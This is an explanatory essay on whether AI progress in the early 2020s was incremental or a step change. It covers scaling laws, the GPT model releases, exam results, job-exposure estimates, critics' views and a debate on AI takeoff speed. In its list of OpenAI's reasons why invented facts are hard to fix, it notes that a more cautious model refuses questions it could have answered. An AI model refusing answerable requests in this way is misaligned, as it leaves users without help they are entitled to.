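# AI progress and industry adoption in the early 2020s: incremental or transformative change?

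## What happened in AI from 2020 to 2023, and what "incremental" and "transformative" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising a face or translating a sentence. The field dates from the 1950s, and by the late 2010s companies relied on it to filter spam, rank search results and recommend films. Most of that software classified, ranked or predicted. Between 2020 and 2023, generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code on request, became good enough for the public to use. Businesses in nearly every industry began to try it, and people have argued ever since about how big a change it was.

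### How a large language model works

Most of the systems in that argument are large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word. A model is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given the start of a sentence, it computes a probability for every token that might come next.

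Training sets the model's parameters. The training software takes a passage of text, computes the model's probabilities for the next token, and measures the error, or loss, as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and about 0.11 if it was 0.9. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. To write, the finished model picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. Training produces more than fluent text because the passages contain many facts and worked problems, and a model can't reliably complete "the capital of Mongolia is" unless its parameters somehow encode the answer.

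Much of the improvement came from scale. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes and found that the loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, text and computing power. For parameters, their formula is L = (K/N)^0.076, where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and K a constant, so doubling N cuts the loss by about 5%. For computing power the exponent is 0.050, so ten times the computing power cuts the loss by only about 11%. Each gain was small and expensive, but the curve held across many orders of magnitude, so a company willing to pay could expect a better model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, presents such laws as local fits to experiments, because the slope differs from one experimental setting to another.

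How developers used their computing power also mattered. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) examined how to divide a fixed amount of it between a bigger model and more text. The computation needed for training is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so more of one means less of the other. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the computing power to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that, for the same tenfold increase, both should grow by a little over three times.

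They tested the idea with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, trained with the same amount of computation, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and needed less computation to run. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, the earlier advice was wrong because Kaplan and colleagues had extrapolated from the early part of training runs.

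### The releases, from GPT-3 to GPT-4

The San Francisco company OpenAI names its models GPT, short for "generative pre-trained transformer". The transformer is a design for language models that Google researchers published in 2017. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3. It had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, compared with 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes for GPT-2 a year earlier.

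Adapting an earlier model to a new task had usually meant retraining it on thousands of labelled examples. With GPT-3, a user could instead describe the task in plain words, perhaps with a few examples, without changing the model's parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% from an instruction alone and 71.2% with examples. The higher score matched the best specially trained models that also had to answer without looking anything up. GPT-3 still did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, noted that GPT-2 had mostly lacked this ability to take on tasks from instructions or a few examples. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that researchers at a workshop on GPT-3 thought it remarkable that such abilities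 came merely from enlarging the model and its training data.

AlphaFold 2, from Google's sister company DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. It is a specialised scientific tool and can't hold a conversation or draft a contract. In November 2020 it scored above 90 out of 100 on the main accuracy measure of CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. DeepMind released the method and the code in July 2021.

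Generative AI reached working programmers in June 2021, when GitHub, Microsoft's service for hosting software projects, previewed Copilot. Copilot suggests lines of code as a programmer types, and it first ran on a relative of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on public code. GitHub put it on general sale a year later. OpenAI showed the first DALL-E, which turns a written description into a picture, in January 2021. In 2022, DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion made this kind of image generator available to the public.

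On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot, to the public as a free research preview. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training early that year (OpenAI, 2022). To teach it to converse, human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They also ranked alternative answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model on those rankings, then adjusted the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scored highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but false answers, could answer differently when a question was reworded, and often padded its answers. Despite these faults, an estimated 100 million people used it within about two months.

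GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023 and accepted images as well as text. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave the model's results on dozens of exams and benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions for comparing AI systems), but withheld its size, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. Guzman's Fortune article, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (2023), described the launch as another move in a heated contest among technology companies. Meta had given researchers its LLaMA models in February, and the start-up Anthropic launched Claude on the same day as GPT-4. Google opened its chatbot Bard a week later. In July Meta let most businesses use Llama 2 for free, and Google announced Gemini in December.

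### Incremental change and step change

Incremental change continues an earlier trend at about its earlier rate. A step change is a jump well above the level that trend would have reached by then. Because both terms are relative to the earlier trend, incremental change can be very fast if that trend was already steep.

The size of language models is a good illustration. Brown and colleagues list the largest ones before GPT-3: 100 million parameters in 2018, then 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and, in February 2020, 17 billion. That is a 170-fold rise in about twenty months, or a tenfold increase roughly every nine months. GPT-3 was ten times the size of the 17-billion model and came less than four months later. That put it about five months ahead of the trend, a much smaller departure than the tenfold jump suggests. Size is easier to track than ability or economic value,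 because people first have to agree on how to measure those.

### General-purpose technology and transformative AI

In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) argued that a few key technologies drive whole eras of growth, and gave the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer as likely examples. They described a general-purpose technology as one that is used in many industries, keeps improving, and makes its users' own research more productive. The last property produces growth, but it also means that the technology's makers and users depend on each other's inventions, and neither can easily foresee what the other will do. If the two sides deal with each other only as buyer and seller, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected both to innovate "too little, too late".

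"Transformative AI" sets a higher bar. The term gained currency through Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, a funder of research and charities. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that sets off a transition at least as momentous as the rise of farming or the industrial revolution. Since that leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

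- It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of its wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- It could itself be the main driver of such a transition, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Karnofsky pointed out that neither definition strictly implies the other. The short one is about AI's effects on the world, while the first two items on the longer list are about what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more.

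The term's meaning soon shifted. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, wrote that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Meanwhile, consultants and the White House were describing AI already on the market as "transforming" business and American life. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to clarify the term with a scale. They consider every transformative change practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it even with the knowledge and resources of its time. They distinguish these changes by how broad and how extreme they are.

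| Level | What the AI could change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life, with a widespread rise in productivity as a key sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | The basic measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

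Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the radical level in this table, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "transformative" for a lower level, roughly what an economist would call a general-purpose technology. Two people can therefore agree about what AI will do and still disagree about whether it is "transformative". The systems of the early 2020s fell far short of Karnofsky's stricter definition. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which describes a strategy game about AI competition, put the generative AI of 2024 well below the radical level.

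### Capability, use and economic effect

The question "Was it a step change?" combines three questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether AI systems became much more capable than they would have if the earlier trend had continued. The second is how quickly and widely people and firms adopted them. The third is economic, and concerns whether output, wages or growth changed.

On a simulated version of the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass before they can practise, GPT-4 scored 298 points out of 400 and GPT-3.5 scored 213. OpenAI placed these scores near the 90th and 10th percentiles of test takers. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports a reanalysis by Martinez that put GPT-4 lower, at the 68th percentile of people sitting the July exam and the 45th of qualified attorneys. Even so, GPT-4 passed and GPT-3.5 fell far short, so there is a case for calling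 the improvement in capability a step change.

The exam result does not measure law firms' use of GPT-4 or its effect on their output. On launch day, OpenAI offered GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers, under a usage cap, and asked software developers to join a waiting list. If one law firm in fifty used it a year later, the exam score would be just as impressive, but the change in use would not be transformative. If every firm used it, but only to draft letters that a lawyer then checked line by line, use would have jumped, but the output of an hour of legal work might hardly have moved.

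ChatGPT is close to the reverse case. OpenAI built it on a model that was already months old and trained it with nearly the same method as an earlier system, InstructGPT. What jumped in November 2022 was mostly use, because ChatGPT gave people free and simple access to abilities that largely existed already. Economic effects can take even longer to appear. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that general-purpose technologies often raise productivity noticeably only after many complementary inventions, so weak growth in the first few years doesn't show whether a technology will eventually matter enormously.

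People who disagree about 2022 and 2023 tend to weigh these questions differently. Those who see a step change argue that the new systems could suddenly do a wide range of intellectual work that earlier AI could not, and that the public's rapid adoption of them confirms this. Those who see incremental change argue that the systems continued years of steady scaling, and that their economic effects will resemble those of earlier software. Others argue that AI is transformative but spreads slowly, because firms need years or decades to reorganise their work around it.

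## The case that 2022 and 2023 were a step change

Two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school called it a tipping point for AI in the *Harvard Business Review*. According to *New Chatbot Could Mean Sweeping Changes for the World of Work* (2022), a summary by the accountants' society NYSSCPA, Mollick acknowledged that versions of GPT had existed for a while but said this one had "crossed a threshold" because it was useful for so many things, from writing software to composing a wedding toast. One of his students had used it to finish a four-hour project in less than an hour. Mollick had used it to write a syllabus, class assignments and lecture notes, though the notes needed editing. These are anecdotes from two weeks of use, but other people soon made the same claim with more evidence.

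In *The Age of AI Has Begun*, published in March 2023, Bill Gates wrote that only two demonstrations of technology had ever struck him as revolutionary. The first was the graphical interface he saw in 1980, which became the basis of Windows. The second came in 2022, after he challenged OpenAI that summer to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement (AP) biology exam, a college-level test for American high-school students, without specific training on its questions. He expected this to take two or three years. By September the model could answer 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions correctly, and an outside expert gave it a 5, the top mark.

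Gates had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016, so his surprise shows that progress exceeded a well-informed observer's expectations, though not necessarily the earlier trend. The gap between models on this exam was small, with OpenAI later reporting a 4 for GPT-3.5 and a 5 for GPT-4.

Elad Gil made the commercial case for a step change in *Early days of AI (and AI Hype Cycle)*, published in August 2023. Gil had worked on machine learning at Google and Twitter and then invested in AI companies, so he had a financial interest in the answer. By his account, nearly every machine-learning start-up before the transformer era failed, because the systems weren't capable enough to open new markets and established companies took most of the value. He thought that business people who saw generative AI as more of the same were like someone who sees the first airplane and calls it a car with wings.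 Airplanes made possible new kinds of travel, logistics and warfare that no improvement to the car would have.

Researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, made the strongest claims. They had early access to GPT-4 and published their findings in March 2023. Their paper, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with broad abilities, such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience, at or above the human level. The researchers reported that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in fields from mathematics to law "without needing any special prompting" (quoted in Axios, *Where AI evolves from here*, 2023). In one test, they asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Its plan put the nail last, on top of the bottle (quoted in part in Fox Business, *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4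 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*).

Sébastien Bubeck, who led the work, explained on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023) why his team chose such odd tasks. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4's training data contained, so a high score on a published benchmark might only mean that the data included the answers. His team therefore made up new problems. Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams in mathematical papers, because he was fairly sure that nobody had put one online. The result was crude but had the horn, legs and tail. The drawing can persuade someone that GPT-4 was good, but it is little evidence of how far GPT-4 stood above the trend, because there is no earlier score to compare it with.

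Bubeck was frank about GPT-4's faults. It could solve olympiad problems and then fail to add two numbers. It couldn't plan ahead, and once it had made a mistake it kept producing justifications for it. When asked where the McDonald's was at Seattle's airport, it gave the wrong gate. He thought its clearest limit was that it couldn't prove theorems humans didn't know how to prove. He wondered what people would make of a future model that proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in the proof-checking language Lean.

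That happened on 20 November 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, released a 17-million-line proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. The limit that Bubeck considered clearest had lasted less than four years. This is good evidence that GPT-4 was an early stage of something large, though it fits a steep, steady climb as well as a sudden jump.

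People who saw 2022 and 2023 as a step change disagreed about AGI. Gates wrote that none of the recent breakthroughs had brought "strong" AI, with goals of its own, substantially closer. Bubeck thought GPT-4 already had a general, though incomplete, form of intelligence. George Siemens, in *Has GPT-4 really passed the startling threshold of human-level artificial intelligence?*, sets out the opposing view that such models only recombine their training data, and quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky's remark that the dawn of AGI "is not yet breaking". The case for a step change doesn't depend on who was right, because a system can fall well short of AGI and still be a large advance over earlier systems.

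### From one general system to nearly free experiments

Put in order, the argument goes like this:

1. One system could do many tasks that nobody had built it for.
2. Anyone could direct it in ordinary language.
3. Therefore the cost of trying AI on a new task fell close to zero.

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) notes that translation, classification and code generation had each required a specialised model, built by expert engineers with data from that field. An insurer that wanted software to sort complaint letters in 2015 would have had to collect thousands of labelled letters and pay engineers to train a model that could do nothing else. In 2023 a clerk could paste a letter into ChatGPT, ask which department should handle it, and then ask the same model to draft a reply.

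Bubeck described an experiment that suggests why varied training data helps. One network trained only on systems of linear equations, and another trained on the same equations plus Wikipedia. The first could solve systems with three variables, like those in its training data, but failed with four, while the second could solve systems with four and five. Bubeck hypothesized that varied data forces a network to develop general components that it can recombine. He linked this to emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

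Ordinary language matters because it lets people instruct a computer without a specialist's help. Gates expected written requests to replace menus and clicking as the main way to control a computer. The launch of ChatGPT had already shown how much a simple chat window could increase the use of an existing model.

If both of these hold, an employee with an idea can test it in five minutes without a budget or approval. Millions of people can then look for uses at the same time, whereas previously a company had to pick a few projects without knowing whether they would work.

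The weak point in this case is that trying a tool is different from relying on it. Mollick warned that ChatGPT "literally does not know what it doesn't know", and Bubeck called GPT-4's answers a good first draft that still needed research. A lawyer can question the model with little effort but may have to look up every case it cites. If checking takes as long as doing the work, the tool saves no time.

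### GPT-4's exam results

The best-known numbers in the case for a step change come from exams. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (December 2022) reported that GPT-3.5 trailed human candidates by about 17% on the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam, though it did far better than guessing. Three months later, GPT-4 passed the whole exam. OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for this or the other exams it reported. Some exam questions had appeared in the training data, so OpenAI also scored each exam without them and reported the lower score.

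| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Law school admission test (LSAT) | 40th percentile | 88th percentile |
| Graduate admission test (GRE), mathematics | 25th percentile | 80th percentile |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 31st–33rd percentile | 99th–100th percentile |
| AP calculus | 1 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 |
| GRE, writing | 54th percentile | 54th percentile |
| AP English literature | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |
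| Hard programming puzzles (LeetCode) | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest | 36 out of 150 | 30 out of 150 |

GPT-4 improved greatly on GPT-3.5 in some subjects and not at all in others. It scored no higher on the writing exams, and its AMC 10 score was what random guessing would earn on average. People preferred its answers to GPT-3.5's on 70% of about 5,200 user requests, a clear improvement but a less dramatic one than its gain on the bar exam.

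In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) doubted OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile, because essays make up half of the bar exam and GPT-4 had shown no progress in writing. He found that the figure matches a chart from the February sitting in Illinois, when most candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July. Using the July chart, he put GPT-4 in the 68th percentile. On the essays alone, GPT-4 scored higher than only about 15% of those who passed.

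He also repeated the multiple-choice section and got 75.6% correct, almost identical to the original 75.7%. He trusted the essay marks less, because the graders weren't trained bar examiners, had no official marking guide, and compared GPT-4's essays with sample "good" answers whose own scores were unpublished. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject his conclusion. It is still fairly safe to say that GPT-4 passed. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gives its score as 297, and even Arizona, which has a high threshold, requires only 273.

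For the step-change argument, the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matters more than GPT-4's exact rank, and the correction narrows that gap but doesn't close it. Martínez puts GPT-3.5 at the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates and GPT-4 at the 62nd. That 60-point difference is still larger than the one on the LSAT, and he himself calls the leap impressive.

Another of his results shows that skill in prompting still mattered in 2023, which qualifies the claim that anyone could direct the model. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when simply asked to answer them, and 79.5% when given careful instructions and worked examples. Those scores correspond to the 70th and 95th percentiles of July candidates.

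### How many jobs the models could affect

Exams measure a few skills, but the step-change view is about work in general. Eloundou and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, tried to estimate how much of that work language models could speed up. The title of their paper, *GPTs are GPTs*, is a pun meaning that generative pre-trained transformers are general-purpose technologies.

They started from O\*NET, an American government-sponsored database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. A task counts as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality, meaning that whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. Raters gave each task one of three labels:

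- **No exposure:** the model saves little time or makes the work worse. Repairing faulty products is an example, since it takes hands.
- **Direct exposure:** a chatbot alone could halve the time. Translating and summarising documents of moderate length belong here.
- **Exposure through software:** a chatbot alone isn't enough, but one can easily imagine a program built on top of it that would be. Prescribing allergy medication got this label, with a doctor still making the final decision.

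Human raters and GPT-4 both labelled the tasks, and their labels matched about two times in three. Eloundou and colleagues calculated a single figure for each occupation by counting directly exposed tasks in full and software-dependent tasks at half weight. If a chatbot could speed up two of a job's ten tasks and future software another four, the job's exposure would be 20% counting the chatbot alone, 60% counting everything, and 40% on the half-weight measure.

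On the half-weight measure, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The 19% depends heavily on the weighting. By the human raters' scores, only 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to the chatbot alone, compared with 49% when all the imagined software was included. Exposure tended to rise with pay, and it was among the highest for writers, translators and survey researchers. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics, had no exposed tasks.

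Exposure is a judgment about what is technically possible, and Eloundou and colleagues say explicitly that they don't predict when or whether firms will adopt the technology. Someone still has to write the software, and a business has to buy it and change its routines. The raters put negotiating contracts in the software category, but that only works if both sides agree to negotiate through a machine. Laws or professional norms may also require a person to decide. The measure doesn't distinguish between a tool that helps a worker and one that replaces the worker. The raters knew language models well but were mostly unfamiliar with the jobs. The scores also don't weight tasks by their importance to the occupation, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that this produces odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

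### What the view predicts

If 2022 and 2023 were a step change in capability, scores on many unrelated benchmarks should have risen above their earlier trends at about the same time, in models from several companies. The large gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is consistent with this, but both models come from one developer. Gates also predicted in March 2023 that developers would largely fix faults such as invented hotels and wrong answers to mathematics problems in less than two years.

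If 2022 and 2023 were a step change, uptake should be very fast wherever one person can decide to try the tool. Even supporters of this view expect large companies to take longer. Gil estimated that they need three to six months to plan and about a year to build, and he expected their first real products in 2024 or 2025. Gates expected health care to take longer than other fields because of testing and regulation. Slow uptake by large companies would therefore count against this view in 2026, but not in 2023.

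A step change in productivity should mean that individual tasks take far less time, which workplace experiments can test directly. The exposure figures also allow a rough calculation for the whole economy, although Eloundou and colleagues don't make one. The calculation assumes that every task takes equal time, that everyone uses the tools wherever they help, and that each exposed task takes exactly half as long. About 15% of tasks were exposed to a chatbot alone, which would save 7.5% of working hours and raise output per hour by about 8%. With the imagined software included, between 47% and 56% of tasks were exposed, and output per hour would rise by 31% to 39%. These assumptions are generous, and Eloundou and colleagues suspected that real time savings would fall short of their raters' estimates. Most of the larger gain also depends on software that nobody had written in 2023, so a few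 years of weak productivity figures would be compatible with a step change, though a decade of them would be much harder to explain.

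## The case that progress was incremental

People who call the progress of 2022 and 2023 incremental usually mean either that the new systems were weaker than they looked, or that they were strong and improving fast but arrived about when a long-running trend would have led people to expect them. Both groups tend to be unimpressed by a new release, but only the second expects rapid improvement to continue.

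### Systems that were weaker than they looked

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, predicted trouble for deep learning eight months before ChatGPT came out. Deep learning is the technique behind language models, in which a large network of simple calculations learns patterns from examples. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), he wrote that it worked best where a rough answer would do, such as finding rabbit photos on a phone, rather than in a hospital or a moving car, where a single error can kill.

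Marcus expected such errors to continue because deep learning copes badly with outliers, cases unlike the training data. A Tesla that was driving itself, for example, recognised neither someone standing in its path nor the stop sign in that person's hand, and the driver had to take over. Marcus also recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Six years later, Marcus wrote, not one radiologist had been replaced.

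Language models made similar errors. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a cold who absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. A newer OpenAI system wrote that, according to some experts, eating a sock helps the brain recover from meditation.

Marcus didn't think bigger models would fix this. The scaling laws track how well a model predicts the next word, which he considered a poor substitute for understanding. He also pointed out that the laws are only observations, like Moore's law, the trend in chip production that held for decades and then arguably slowed. Models larger than GPT-3 had already shown smaller gains on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

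He wanted to combine deep learning with symbol manipulation, an older approach in which programs apply explicit rules. The rules of algebra, for example, work for any numbers, including ones the program has never processed. As evidence he cited a 2021 contest in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time, so players can't memorise it. A purely rule-based program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

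When GPT-4 appeared a year later, Marcus wrote in Communications of the ACM that it was both amazing and a failure. He thought it was quantitatively but not qualitatively better than GPT-3.5, and that OpenAI's own list of its limits read like his earlier essay. GPT-4 still made things up, even when Microsoft's search engine Bing supplied it with current web pages. He wouldn't have relied on it to guide robots or scientific discovery.

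Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, said in January 2023 that ChatGPT's underlying techniques were "not particularly innovative", according to NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*. ChatGPT used the transformer design and learned by predicting text, and LeCun traced the first neural network language model to Yoshua Bengio, about twenty years earlier. He also said that half a dozen start-ups had very similar technology, according to Digital Journal. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) similarly describes ChatGPT as an overnight sensation that rested on decades of research.

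LeCun also doubted that human feedback could cure the invented facts. In a tweet quoted by Digital Trends, he wrote that it "merely mitigates the most frequent mistakes". OpenAI's own launch post gives some support to both halves of that remark. Asked about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015, the older InstructGPT replied that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. But OpenAI also gave three reasons why the problem was hard to fix:

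- During reinforcement learning, the training software has no reliable source of truth to check answers against.
- A model trained to be more cautious refuses questions that it could have answered correctly.
- The human trainers write answers based on what they know, whereas the right answer for a model depends on what the model knows. A trainer who confidently writes down an obscure date may be teaching the model to state dates confidently whether it knows them or not.

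In *Evolution not revolution* (2023), Marcel Scharth, a business analytics lecturer at the University of Sydney, judged GPT-4 to be essentially a scaled-up GPT-3.5 with safety improvements. Its ability to take in images wasn't unique, because Microsoft had released Kosmos-1, which could also do this, a few weeks earlier. Human judges preferred GPT-4's answers to those of the most advanced GPT-3.5 variant only about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

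GPT-4's overall win rate of 61% can hide a large gap on difficult work, where a business would notice it. Many everyday requests are simple enough for both models to handle well, and the judges would split about evenly on those. If half of the requests were like that, GPT-4 must have won about 72% of the rest to reach 61% overall.

### How these criticisms have held up

LeCun was right that the technology was widely shared. He said OpenAI would soon face competition, and within about two months it did. But Carpenter (2023), in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative.'*, points out that Meta had already tried similar technology twice, with poor results. Its chatbot BlenderBot 3 was sometimes incoherent or offensive, and Meta withdrew the demo of Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days. Combining known parts well was evidently difficult. LeCun's argument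 counts against a scientific breakthrough in November 2022, but it doesn't show that nothing important changed.

Marcus was right about GPT-4's faults, and Sébastien Bubeck, who admired the model far more, described many of the same ones. Marcus was much less accurate in suggesting that the technology was nearing its limits. Some of his evidence came from Gopher, which the smaller Chinchilla outperformed later that month, so part of the apparent limit may have come from using resources poorly.

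Several of the specific weaknesses are gone. Scharth noted that GPT-4 showed more reliable common sense than GPT-3.5, and no current chatbot would say that the juice drinker dies. Arithmetic is no longer a serious obstacle, since a model can write a short program and run it. The doubt about scientific discovery now looks the least justified, at least in mathematics, where Anthropic's Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

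That proof also gives Marcus a partial defence. Lean, the program that checked it, works purely by symbol manipulation, accepting a step only if it follows from explicit rules. A deep-learning model produced the argument and Lean verified it, which is close to the combination he recommended. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he said the 2022 essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence. That claim is hard to test now because developers have added new training methods and tools as well as making models bigger.

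Other limits have lasted. Chatbots still state false things fluently, and users still can't easily tell which answers to distrust. On Christmas Day 2022, Marcus predicted that GPT-4 would make stupid errors that were hard to foresee, and that its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would stay unreliable. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, he returned to that list in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* and was no more impressed. The argument over reasoning also continues. In 2026 MIT Technology Review ran the headline "Don't be fooled—LLMs don't reason". That may be true if "reasoning" means a particular kind of inner process, but it is no longer a good guide to which problems the systems can solve.

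Hospitals also still employ radiologists, though this reflects law, liability and the rest of a radiologist's job as much as it reflects image reading. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, using laser sensors and detailed maps. A critic of deep learning could reasonably say that these taxis took much longer to arrive than its enthusiasts had promised.

### Strong systems on a smooth curve

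The other version of the incremental view appeared in a 2008 debate about the future of AI between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hanson expected a gradual revolution, in which each invention makes the next one possible, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the debate as the prelude to a later argument.

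Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" that AI would go gradually from being useful to being far more capable than people, a transition known as takeoff. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay point by point, and the two then debated it online. MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November, a year before ChatGPT was released.

Christiano's case was mostly about money and competition. If a company could raise a large sum to train a system that would transform the world, then six months earlier someone would have had good reason to raise half as much for a slightly worse system and earn the profits in the meantime. When many well-funded teams are looking for improvements, they find the easy ones early, so nobody gets far ahead. He therefore expected "crappy coding assistants", then slightly less crappy ones, and so on until they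 sped up programming a great deal.

He allowed for sudden jumps in neglected areas, such as when a large laboratory took over from individual programmers with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. By his account, such jumps become rarer as investment grows.

Yudkowsky replied that a small change in design can produce a huge change in results. His examples included the difference between humans and chimpanzees, the Wright brothers, whose earlier prototypes weren't just slower versions of the Flyer, and Bitcoin, which had no predecessor that shared nearly all its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

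A nuclear reactor is the clearest example of a small change in one quantity causing a large change in another. Each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the size of a generation divided by the size of the one before it. If the factor is 0.999, the reaction dies out, and only about one neutron in 22,000 is left after 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold over the same period. A plot of the multiplication factor alone would show only a small, smooth rise from 0.999 to 1.001.

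Christiano's main objection was that Yudkowsky claimed credit for past surprises without making predictions that could fail. For Codex, the OpenAI model behind Copilot, Christiano guessed that revenue would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Starting from 2021, that comes to at most about $320 million in 2026. AI coding tools passed that figure well before 2026, so he underestimated the pace.

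Yudkowsky would not rule out either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two. He thought both men would mostly extrapolate existing trends in the short run, and that they mainly disagreed about what would happen near the end. The events of 2022 and 2023 are therefore a weak test of their views, although in the comments they found one near-term question on which their odds differed, the International Mathematical Olympiad.

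### Straight lines in the wrong variables

Readers of the exchange applied the argument to GPT-3. One had plotted the error of successive language models on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text long used to test next-word prediction. GPT-3's error was ahead of the trend by only one or two years of ordinary progress, and its size by about five months. The reader found GPT-3 hardly shocking on either measure.

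Another reader answered that these were "straight lines in the wrong variables", because people cared about whether a language model could be sold, hold a conversation or find a security flaw. If GPT-3 was the first one with a commercial market, then revenue from such models was zero for years and then suddenly rose. The Penn Treebank trend could have predicted this only if someone had known in advance which score would make a model worth paying for, and nobody did. The writer Gwern Branwen made the same complaint more sharply, saying that nothing about an error of 0.80 on that test explained why a model with that score was useful when one at 0.90 was nearly useless.

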